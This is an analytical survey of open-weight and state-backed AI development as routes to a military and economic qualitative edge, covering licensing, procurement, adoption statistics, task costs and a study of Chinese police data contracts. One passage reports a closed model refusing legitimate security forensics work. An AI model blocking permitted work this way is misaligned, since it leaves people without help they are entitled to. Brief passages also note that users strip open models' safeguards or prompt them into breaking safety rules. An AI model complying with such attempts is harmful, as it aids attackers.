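# Open-source and state-backed AI development as routes to a qualitative capability edge

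## The two routes and what a qualitative edge means

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and many want better systems than their rivals have. Two routes to this goal recur in policy debate. On the open route, a state takes models that developers have published for anyone to download and adapts them to its own needs. On the state-backed route, a government gives chosen firms money, contracts and data, and the firms train models on material that no rival holds. Both routes are meant to produce what military planners call a qualitative edge, an advantage that comes from having better systems rather than more of them. Some analysts doubt that either route is decisive, and look instead to computing power and to how well armed forces use AI.

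### How developers make a model

The models in question are general-purpose, and a single one can write text and code, summarise documents or interpret images. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

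The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then "pre-train" the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training makes the base model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset (a large collection of radiological images, for instance), and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Developers then add an interface, filters and connections to other software before releasing the system.

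Pre-training takes enormous amounts of data and compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them). Post-training takes less compute but a great deal of labour. Technical talent matters throughout. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, lists talent with compute, data, chip manufacturing, energy and cloud capacity among the inputs that a small number of firms and countries often control. The Safety Report estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that starts from someone else's finished model skips pre-training, the stage that needs the most compute and data.

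Distillation is another shortcut. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so they don't need the teacher's weights. The method spreads existing abilities and requires a stronger model to copy from, so it helps followers more than it helps laboratories at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

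A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Outsiders use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, and the developer can monitor, filter or cut off their use. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. Examples include Llama 4, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers usually keep the training data and training code for these models private, so users can modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

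Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires more than releasing a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe its origin, scope and selection. Most commercial models do not meet this definition. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source practice in organisations, counts the research models OLMo and Pythia as open-source AI, but not Llama or Mixtral, which is made by the French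 company Mistral.

Everyday usage is much looser. The Beijing company Moonshot AI called its Kimi K3 model open-source when it published the weights in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, although the weights came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence. Oxford Analytica, a consultancy on political and economic risk, also classes Llama as open source. Critics call the more generous of these claims "open washing", which Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, traces to the gap between what firms say about openness and what their terms allow. The Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself develops open models, accept the criticism. Their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes most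 "open source" frontier models as open-weight and treats openness as a spectrum.

For armed forces, the most important distinction is whether a model's weights are public. Dahlgren (2024) draws this distinction in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A ministry that holds the weights can run a model on its own isolated machines, retune it with government data, and hire a different contractor to maintain it later. If the weights are public, its adversary can do the same. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, points out in *Geopolitical Considerations* that American developers cannot tell when or how a foreign military is using weights that it runs locally. Tse and colleagues observe that a closed model can be opened at any time, but nobody can recall an open one.

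### State-backed firms and exclusive data

A state-backed enterprise is a firm that a government owns, finances or favours with contracts and data. Outright state ownership is a poor description of the best-known Chinese AI start-ups. Beijing has treated AI as a strategic technology since 2017, and Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that it has recently launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. The state is thus often one investor among several. In September 2026, for example, TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* reported that the national AI fund was joining the backers of Kling, the AI unit of the video company Kuaishou.

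Such backing can be hard to see, as Moonshot's ownership shows. Cheng (2026), writing in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported that the company had taken on a Beijing municipal AI fund, a Shanghai state-backed fund and the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile as shareholders. WireScreen (2026), a firm that analyses corporate records, then traced the holdings of funds and partnerships back to their investors and found that 18 government bodies indirectly held a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund had the largest share, at 7.4%. None of the 18 appeared on the direct share register. A stake of that size gives influence even though it is well short of a majority, and WireScreen concludes that asking whether such a firm is private or state-owned is the wrong question.

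Other countries besides China also provide state backing, and they differ largely in how much they give and how they give it. Fortune (2026) contrasts China's state-anchored funding rounds with the American reliance on private capital, but adds that the Trump administration has begun investing in some rare-earth and semiconductor firms. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, reports that governments in general are forming deeper partnerships with domestic technology companies, which is bringing commercial and military work closer together.

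A government can offer data as well as money. Exclusive, or proprietary, data are data that one state or firm holds and that rivals cannot buy or collect, such as surveillance video from a country's own streets or footage from its own drones in combat. Oxford Analytica argues that data on fields such as healthcare, finance and defence take years or decades to curate, and often require regulatory access that outsiders cannot easily get. By contrast, every well-funded laboratory can gather roughly the same text from the public internet. Exclusive data may still be of little use for training a model if nobody has labelled them or if they record conditions that a future war will not repeat.

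### What counts as a qualitative edge

The idea of a qualitative edge predates AI and appeals most to states that expect to be outnumbered. Israel is the standard example. Chandler explains in *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge Versus Potential Technological Compromise* that the country has always had fewer forces than its foes and so has relied on having better ones to survive. The United States has made a legal commitment to preserve that edge. The U.S. Congress's *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008* defines a "qualitative military edge" as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat from a single state, a coalition or a non-state group, while sustaining minimal damage and casualties, through superior weapons, command systems and intelligence capabilities "possessed in sufficient quantity".

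The act also requires the president to assess Israel's position continuously and report to Congress at fixed intervals, so that the edge is maintained. When the United States proposes a major arms sale to any other country in the Middle East, the formal certification must include a finding that the sale will not harm Israel's edge.

The phrase about quantity applies to AI with little change. Quality does not replace numbers, so a superb model that only one headquarters can use would not meet the American definition, just as a few excellent prototypes would not. The certification rule is harder to transfer. Washington protects Israel's edge partly by controlling what its neighbours may buy, which works because a seller can refuse to supply a fighter aircraft. Open weights can't be controlled this way, because once a developer publishes them, every state in the region can have them. An edge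 that starts from an open model must therefore come from something the state adds, such as private data, more compute or quicker integration into its forces.

How long a lead lasts matters as much as its quality. A brief lead is one that rivals erase within months by building or downloading a comparable model. Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier about that quickly, though the current size of the gap and the best way to measure it are disputed. A decisive lead lasts long enough, or rests on something scarce enough, to change the outcome of a contest. A brief lead could also be decisive if a war broke out during it, but more often it expires before an army has bought, tested and fielded anything that uses the better model.

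How much a lead is worth also depends on who is competing. In Späth's account, the United States and China are in a race where superiority at the frontier helps decide who dominates. Other states are not in that race, because they can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without a frontier model of their own. This helps a middle power avoid falling behind, but it is less helpful for getting ahead of a neighbour, who can download the same model.

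### Potential and propensity

An advantage in technology still has to be turned into an advantage in practice. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British defence and foreign ministries, provides terms for describing this step. It defines strategic advantage as a position in which an actor is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a given contest, crisis or conflict. An actor's potential for advantage is its raw capacity, which comes from its resources, economic size, population and geography. Its propensity for advantage is how much of that potential it can turn into useful effects, which depends on how well the state apparatus works and how dynamic its industry, universities and wider society are. Its performance is how it does in a particular contest, which also depends on opponents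 and luck.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one state has a potential of 100 and converts a fifth of it into military effect, while another has a potential of 60 and converts half. The state with less potential ends up with more military effect, 30 against 20. Real capacities can't be measured in such units, and Black and colleagues, who did the work in four weeks, offer their framework as a basis for further debate. Still, it is a useful way to sort the arguments about AI. Better models, more chips and richer data all add to potential. Propensity depends on more mundane factors. Black and colleagues name several that hold defence ministries back, such as a shortage of skilled staff, fragmented data and procurement systems built for hardware that changes slowly. An organisation's ability to overcome such obstacles is usually called adoption capacity.

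### Where the routes overlap

A developer can be both open and state-backed, although commentators often present the two routes as opposites. Openness concerns what a developer does with a finished model, while state backing concerns where the money and data to build it come from. All four combinations exist, including state-financed firms that release their weights and firms without state investors that keep theirs private.

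| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Llama 4 (Meta) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| **State-backed** | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, with state funds among its shareholders) | Maven Smart System (the Pentagon's targeting and planning system, with software from Palantir) |

Maven belongs in the last cell because the state supplies both the contract and the military data, although Palantir, the American data-analysis company behind it, is not state-owned and Maven is a complete system rather than a single model. Späth reports that Claude has also powered Maven, so the same closed model can serve both private customers and a state project.

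The two routes can also be combined in one system. Dahlgren expects that defence contractors could take an open model as a secure baseline and modify it with classified information. Only the additions would be closed, so the owner's advantage would depend on how much they mattered. A state can therefore use both openness and secrecy, but it has to judge which ingredient is hard for others to match, and the three positions differ on this.

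Dahlgren and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argue for openness in different forms. Their case is that the gains come from adapting and deploying capable models, and that open models are the easiest to adapt, run securely and improve. The case for state-backed firms with exclusive data rests on Oxford Analytica's claim that superior data bring a lasting edge, and on the further claim that a government can give its chosen firms data that no rival can obtain. A third position combines Späth's stress on compute with the attention Black and colleagues give to adoption. On this view, the advantage goes to states with the most computing power and to armed forces that change their working practice fastest, wherever their models come from.

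## The case that open models spread advanced capability widely

Supporters of open models argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other countries can download them and reach nearly the same capability with some local work, without repeating the original investment. Most people who hold this view welcome that outcome, but Scharre (2026), an analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), regrets it. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre argues that the United States no longer has a discernible advantage in drones and AI, the technologies now changing warfare, and won't be able to gain one.

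### From one training run to many users

The argument is that copying finished weights costs almost nothing, so one developer pays for the training and every later user starts from the result. The weights already contain general knowledge, so users only have to fine-tune their copy to add what is local, such as a ministry's forms and vocabulary or a language the original developer neglected. That takes far less data than pre-training, and the user often already has it. The user can then run the adapted model on its own machines, although the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware. Documents stay on site, and no supplier can refuse a request, change the terms or switch the model off.

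This case depends on copying being easy. In one scenario in Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize*, progress is fast and copying is easy, so smaller states can quickly adopt frontier capabilities through open models and commercial services, and extra computing power gives a temporary advantage at best. In the other, progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, so states with few resources come to depend on whoever controls the infrastructure.

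Scharre argues that AI will be easier to copy than stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, which gave the United States a long lead, because commercial firms develop AI and their innovations spread around the world fairly quickly. Scharre expects that within a few months China's military will have models as capable as those American forces used against Iran, and that similar tools will reach "every military and nonstate group on the planet". Much of the essay's evidence concerns drones, however. In 39 days of war Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. That is good evidence that cheap technology can hurt a stronger opponent, but Iran had to build those weapons in factories, and the war provides little evidence about what a downloaded model would add.

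### Armed forces and their suppliers

Dahlgren argues for open models by analogy with military maintenance. Armed forces have often struggled to keep equipment running at a reasonable cost because the manufacturer held the technical data. When the US Army chose its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it turned down a bid $3.6 billion cheaper than the winner's. The cheaper bidder hadn't fully met the requirements for modular design, and the winner gave full access to the data that maintenance crews need.

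Dahlgren sees model weights as the AI equivalent of those data. A model in military use will need retuning as conditions change, and the performance of closed models can drift. A ministry that builds on an open model can have several firms compete to retune it. With a closed model, it has to go back to the developer, which is unlikely to give the weights to a rival contractor. Even a ministry that prefers a closed model gains some bargaining power if an open one is available.

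Dahlgren also expects open models to widen the pool of suppliers. Training is so expensive that the industry tends towards a few large firms, and a small contractor can enter only if it has an existing model to build on. A ministry that ran an open model itself would not have to certify an outside developer, and outsiders could search the published weights for weaknesses. Specialists could also serve needs that big vendors neglect, such as searching documents by meaning, where open models led most performance tables when Dahlgren wrote in 2024.

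Open-source software offers a precedent, since Linux-derived systems already run on Navy warships and missile-warning satellites. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) draws the same comparison, though Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Dahlgren calls the evidence for defence benefits preliminary, gives no estimate of savings, and asks the Pentagon to collect the data needed to make one.

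Two disputes in 2026 showed the problem with relying on AI suppliers. In the first, Anthropic limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes, and the relationship collapsed. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Retired US Army general Dees (2026) wrote in *A retired general's warning* that renting closed systems gives a few private firms "effective veto power" over how the country uses AI.

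The other dispute affected customers far beyond the Pentagon. On 12 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to disable both worldwide. They stayed unavailable for about 20 days. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, a near-frontier model that anyone could download. In July, Marks (2026), a former commander of the US Army's intelligence centre, argued in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network. Open-weight systems, by contrast, can run on a state's own infrastructure whatever the vendor's priorities.

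The June shutdown is strong evidence for this part of the case, because it cut off customers who had no dispute with the supplier and no recourse. But it supports controlling the weights more than publishing them. Dees asks for models that the United States and its closest allies can control, audit and deploy, and suggests that the government might lead their development itself. A ministry could also get that independence by licensing a firm's weights privately. Publishing the weights adds competition to maintain the model and wider scrutiny of its flaws, but it also gives the model to everyone else.

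### Middle powers

Most countries cannot build a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that they can still benefit, because most of AI's economic and strategic value will come from adapting models and building them into existing work. The institute advises governments not to train national models from scratch, since such models soon fall behind, and to spend the money instead on skilled people, well-kept datasets, shared tests and procurement rules that favour open standards. It also expects small, specialised models to do much of the valuable work, which would reward knowledge of the task more than scale.

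The institute uses Ukraine as its example. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the country's acting digital minister, writes in the paper's foreword that Ukraine is building its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. In his words, "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Poorer countries have similar motives. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

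The institute acknowledges that open models are "not a silver bullet" for sovereignty and describes two ways a country could still become dependent. A free model may come with paid infrastructure, as when Huawei marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. Or a country may build so many applications around one family of models that switching becomes too costly. Countries could also lose access to new open models. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) asked whether the world should rely on American AI or on increasingly capable Chinese open models, and CNAS has since reported that Beijing announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from open weights. Such controls would not affect copies already downloaded, but users could be left maintaining an ageing model.

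The institute says its advice would hold even if the gap between open and closed models widened, because adoption will always depend partly on cost and adaptability. This argument is convincing for public services, where an assistant a year behind the best can still process forms, but less so for cyber operations or electronic warfare, where a somewhat weaker system may lose.

### Evidence that open models have spread

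No one can count every use of an open model, because people run them privately. The best substitute is download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also excluded downloads of models that were at least a year old at the time, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

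Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, developers with no stated affiliation accounted for 33.8% of downloads and international or online communities for another 23.8%. Chinese developers had 17.1% and American ones 15.8%. Many of the unaffiliated developers and communities publish modified versions of other people's models, so their shares are direct evidence that outsiders copy and adapt them. Some of this work, such as tools for making art, has little strategic value.

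The ability to use and modify models has spread more than the ability to rebuild them. Models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that the success of DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, may signal a new concentration among producers even as the number of users grows.

China's share is larger in measures that trace models back to their origin. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63% of newly published derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions) were based on Chinese models. The brief also repeats the 17.1% and 15.8% figures as shares of all downloads, though they cover only models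 from the preceding year. It warns that no central source has complete information.

Scientific papers offer a different kind of evidence, because authors usually name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles published up to June 2026 for model names, then used trained classifiers to remove papers that only mentioned a model without using it. This left 157,446 papers. Those that used a single family of models are the most telling, since their authors were choosing a tool rather than comparing several. Among these papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then 44.0% used an open-weight family, and Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%.

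Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote only 24.8% of the 2026 papers but account for 44.0% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023. Dunivin concludes that the trend is not a general turn towards open science. After adjustment for field and date, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0% used another open model, compared with 9.2% and 18.5% of papers with no visible link to China. Open models are therefore a normal research tool outside China too, used in more than a quarter of these papers. The classifier that judged whether authors had really used a model was right 89% of the time, so small differences between the shares mean little.

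Commercial use has grown as well, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach many companies' models through one service. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reported on OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In the study, Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, and averaged 13% that year. Despite the headline, these figures cover only OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on OpenRouter data because its customers are a limited group and its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to reach elsewhere.

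In June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open, according to Business Standard's summary of a Mozilla report. Closed models still led in the number of requests, with Google alone handling 28.7%. Open models do more of the long jobs, such as coding, that use many tokens per task. Some of the June surge may also have come from customers who had just lost access to Fable.

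Mozilla's report included a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData. Mozilla puts its size at more than 950 developers, while Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, gives 1,494. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of those using open models, 51% had them running in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

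Company size also made little difference for open models. Their production rate was 53% at small businesses and 57% at large enterprises, while the rate for closed models rose from 54% to 73%. Business Standard adds that AI projects reached production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% when organisations did everything themselves. SlashData surveyed developers rather than armies, but the pattern is a problem for the levelling argument because, although everyone can easily download a model, a large budget alone doesn't make it much easier to put one to work.

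### What a million tasks cost

Price is the simplest reason why open models spread. In July 2026 the Hindustan Times published figures from the research firm Artificial Analysis on the average cost per task of running models through a standard set of tests. DeepSeek's most capable model cost $0.04 per task, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $0.95 and Anthropic's Fable cost $2.75. At those rates, a ministry that ran a million such tasks, for example summarising reports or checking procurement files, would pay $40,000 for DeepSeek's model, $950,000 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 million for Fable.

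| Model | Weights | Price per task | One million tasks | One billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's most capable model | Open | $0.04 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Kimi K3 | Open (published after the price was measured) | $0.95 | $950,000 | $950 million |
| Fable | Closed | $2.75 | $2.75 million | $2.75 billion |

At a million tasks, the most expensive option costs almost 70 times as much as the cheapest, a difference of $2.71 million that a large defence ministry would hardly notice but a small country's tax office might. At a billion tasks, which software agents working around the clock could reach, price would begin to limit even rich states. The table also shows that openness alone doesn't make a model cheap. K3, which was close to the frontier in July, cost about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model and a third as much as Fable.

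The cost of fixing mistakes can reverse the ranking. If each failed task takes $10 of an official's time to put right, Fable pays for itself against DeepSeek's model if it completes about 27 more tasks in every hundred. If a failure costs $100, it needs to complete fewer than three more. Cheap open models therefore suit large volumes of routine work, and the more expensive model is worth its price where errors are expensive. The figures assume that the ministry buys the models as an online service. For secret work on its own machines, it would pay for hardware, electricity and staff, and the price per task would depend on how heavily it used the machines.

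Open weights keep prices low partly because any company with servers can sell access to them. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July, and the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Users of closed models benefit too. Mozilla's report says that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs $0.40, and attributes much of the fall to open releases that forced rivals to cut their prices.

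### Who gains what

With open weights, any state, firm or research group with modest means and competent staff can now have a model that would have been among the world's best some months earlier. The leading laboratories still build the most capable models.

The countries that gain most are those that could never have trained such a model and feared losing access to someone else's. They gain useful capability and the freedom to keep using it after a dispute with a supplier or its government. Large military powers gain less, chiefly lower prices and a wider choice of contractors. The United States also bears an offsetting loss, because it has invested most heavily in the frontier. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that this investment could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. American companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase already use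 Chinese models, as The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) complains.

### Adversaries and armed groups

Adversaries can use open models in the same way as allies, and supporters of open models admit it. Dees writes that China and its partners are adapting open models for military and intelligence work. CNAS argued for American open models a few days after a news report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models, and it conceded that hostile users can remove an open model's safety features. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer open models a national priority and acknowledges that users can often strip out safeguards easily.

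Armed groups may gain more from open models than hostile states do, relative to what they had before. A government can build or buy its own system, but a closed provider could close a terrorist group's account if it discovered the group among its customers. Open weights remove that obstacle. Before today's open models existed, Brookings (2021) discussed how AI might reach non-state actors and proposed international norms that might slow the transfer without preventing it. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) writes, "Advanced violence is democratizing." Fishman's forecast also depends on better robotics, sensors and energy production, so such a group would need more than a model.

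The danger is most immediate in hacking, which requires little beyond computers and skill. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to some of their strongest models so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses first, but this advantage is temporary. Scharre quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that the leading cyber capabilities of April 2026 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

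The evidence on biological weapons is older. In 2024, Dahlgren cited exercises in which teams with language models performed about as well as teams without them. Models have improved so much since then that those results are now weak reassurance.

Supporters reply that defenders need open models too. Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face that left the company's security team with more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to examine. A closed model's safety rules blocked the work, so the team used an open model and reconstructed the break-in within hours, without sending sensitive data outside the company. The example supports their point, but attackers would also value a model whose safety rules don't block their work.

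Marks replies, more practically, that other countries will keep releasing open weights whatever Washington decides. If so, an American ban would do little to keep capable models from armed groups, who could download Chinese ones. Chinese models may even suit these groups better, since the Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese open models far easier than American ones to prompt into breaking their safety rules.

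## The case that state-backed firms with exclusive data pull ahead

Since anyone can download an open model, supporters of the state-backed route look for a lasting edge in data that nobody else holds. Their argument has five steps:

1. Models improve when developers train them on more and better data.
2. The state holds some data, such as police video, for which private firms have no good substitute.
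3. The state can give these data to firms of its choice.
4. Once the firms' products are in use, they generate more data, which improve the next version.
5. Rivals cannot copy the data, so the lead lasts.

The argument depends on every step being true. State data add little if private firms can gather data that are nearly as good, and the lead is brief if rivals can collect their own. The evidence is strongest on how state data affect the firms that receive them, and much weaker on whether the resulting lead lasts.

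### From consumer data to state data

The best-known version of the idea comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based venture capitalist who had worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google. In the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, quoted in The Wire China, Lee called data the new oil and wrote that "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Lee made the same comparison in a speech that September (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*).

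Lee's evidence concerned consumers. According to CBS News, Lee said that people in China ordered ten times as many takeaways as Americans, made 50 times as many mobile payments and hired 300 times as many shared bicycles. Private companies collect those records and use them mainly to predict what customers will do next. The records are of little help in teaching a model to write code or interpret a satellite image. The comparison with oil is also flawed, because one set of data, unlike a barrel of oil, can be used more than once and can train any number of models.

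By 2025 the emphasis had moved from the volume of data to access to it. Oxford Analytica, for example, judged that data matter more than the choice between open and closed models. The firm expected data from factory equipment, wind turbines and farm machinery to be especially valuable. It doubted that synthetic (software-generated) data could soon replace real data, because models trained mainly on synthetic data cope badly with real situations.

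This is a consultancy's forecast, and it does not measure how much a data advantage is worth. It also does not argue for state ownership, and some of its examples are banks and telecoms companies that adapt open models to their customer records. The case for state-backed firms therefore needs separate evidence that government data make a difference to the firms that get them.

### A test with police contracts

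The most careful evidence comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which studies China's facial-recognition industry. To recognise faces reliably, an algorithm needs many images of the same people from different angles. China's police collect such images through street cameras and hire AI firms to process them. A 2018 contract from a police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm that wins such a contract can train an algorithm on the police data and then adapt it for, say, a shop that wants to track customers.

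The three economists begin with a model of a firm that sells software to both the state and private customers. Its commercial output, Q, depends on government data (G) and private data (P). It also depends on inputs that serve both kinds of work, such as data-management software (S), and on inputs that commercial projects can't share with government ones, such as engineers' time (N). If two identical firms win contracts that differ only in how much government data they provide, the effect on commercial output is:

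ΔQ/ΔG = ∂Q/∂G + (∂Q/∂P × ΔP/ΔG) + (∂Q/∂S × ΔS/ΔG) + (∂Q/∂N × ΔN/ΔG)

The first term on the right is the direct gain from reusing government data, or algorithms trained on them, in commercial products. The private-data term is negative if the firm uses police video in place of data it would have gathered itself. The term for shared inputs is positive if handling huge police datasets teaches the firm to manage data better. The last term is negative if police work takes engineers away from commercial projects. We can't tell from theory alone whether the sum is positive. It could be zero if private data are a close enough substitute, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the state holds data firms can't replace.

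To support that claim, the economists quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, who said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) cites a national survey in which enterprises contributed about 90% of the growth in China's data output in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because Li's concerns control of existing data and the survey's concerns production of new data. Neither measures how useful the data is for training. The state clearly dominates street video of faces, but its dominance in text is much less clear.

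### How the study isolated the effect of data

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the firms' products using the Chinese industry ministry's software register, where firms must record new releases and major upgrades. They then trained a neural network on 13,000 hand-labelled products to sort the software by intended customer. In testing, it was correct 72% of the time, so the split between government and commercial products is approximate.

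Because the researchers couldn't see which data the police handed over, they counted the high-resolution cameras that governments in each prefecture, the administrative level below a province, had already bought, and divided by population. A dense network films the same faces repeatedly, which makes the footage better training data. The researchers classed a firm's first police contract as "data-rich" if the prefecture had more cameras per head than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. In the sample, 387 firms started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

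The researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms and for industry-wide trends, because a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effect of data with growth that a firm would have achieved anyway. Any police contract brings money, reputation and contacts, so they also compared firms that won data-rich contracts with firms that won data-scarce ones. This triple-differences design isolates the extra output associated with richer data.

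| Extra software products three years after the first police contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference of about two commercial products equals 20.2% of the pre-contract level. Police work didn't crowd out commercial work, since both kinds of output rose. But firms with data-scarce contracts saw about three-quarters of the commercial gain that firms with data-rich contracts did. Police contracts seem to help firms a good deal, and somewhat more when they come with rich data.

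The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The difference did not grow steadily either. It was about 1.0 after one year, fell to 0.5 after 18 months, and rose to 1.9 after three years.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious worry about the estimate is that better firms win better contracts, and to some extent they did. Firms that started with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital on average ($35.3 million against $19.9 million) and had already produced more software. However, the two groups' output had not been diverging before they received the contracts. The estimate also barely changed when the researchers allowed the effects of each firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output to vary over time.

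Data-rich contracts might also differ in other ways. Heavily watched prefectures could be richer markets, pay more or set different tasks, so the researchers controlled for local income, contract value and the wording of the contracts. A prestigious contract might attract investors and customers, so they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won government work, since investors would learn little from another contract. To check whether political connections explained the effect, they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then those from a firm's home province. The effect remained in all these tests, and also when they counted only major releases or only video software, which needs the most data.

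They then asked whether firms gained from the data themselves or from learning to manage large datasets. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to write more software for storing and transmitting data. But the effect on commercial products hardly changed when the researchers controlled for firms' earlier experience with such software, which suggests that firms reused the data or the algorithms directly. Bidding fits this explanation too. According to the researchers' summary for VoxChina, data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, as expected if firms would accept less income to get the data.

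Some doubt remains because cameras per head measure how much data a firm could have seen, not how much it received. A police force with many cameras may also demand more of its suppliers in ways its contracts don't show, and those demands can push a firm to improve.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it covers only part of the five-step argument. It counts software products but doesn't measure how well they work. It concerns face recognition before 2020, a narrow task for which the state had an unusually large supply of the right data. The study compares Chinese firms with one another, so it can't show that any of them gained a lasting lead over foreign rivals. The firms that benefited were typically private contractors, so the study tests access to state data and not state ownership. It also has no evidence on armed forces, so it can't show whether civilian data help them.

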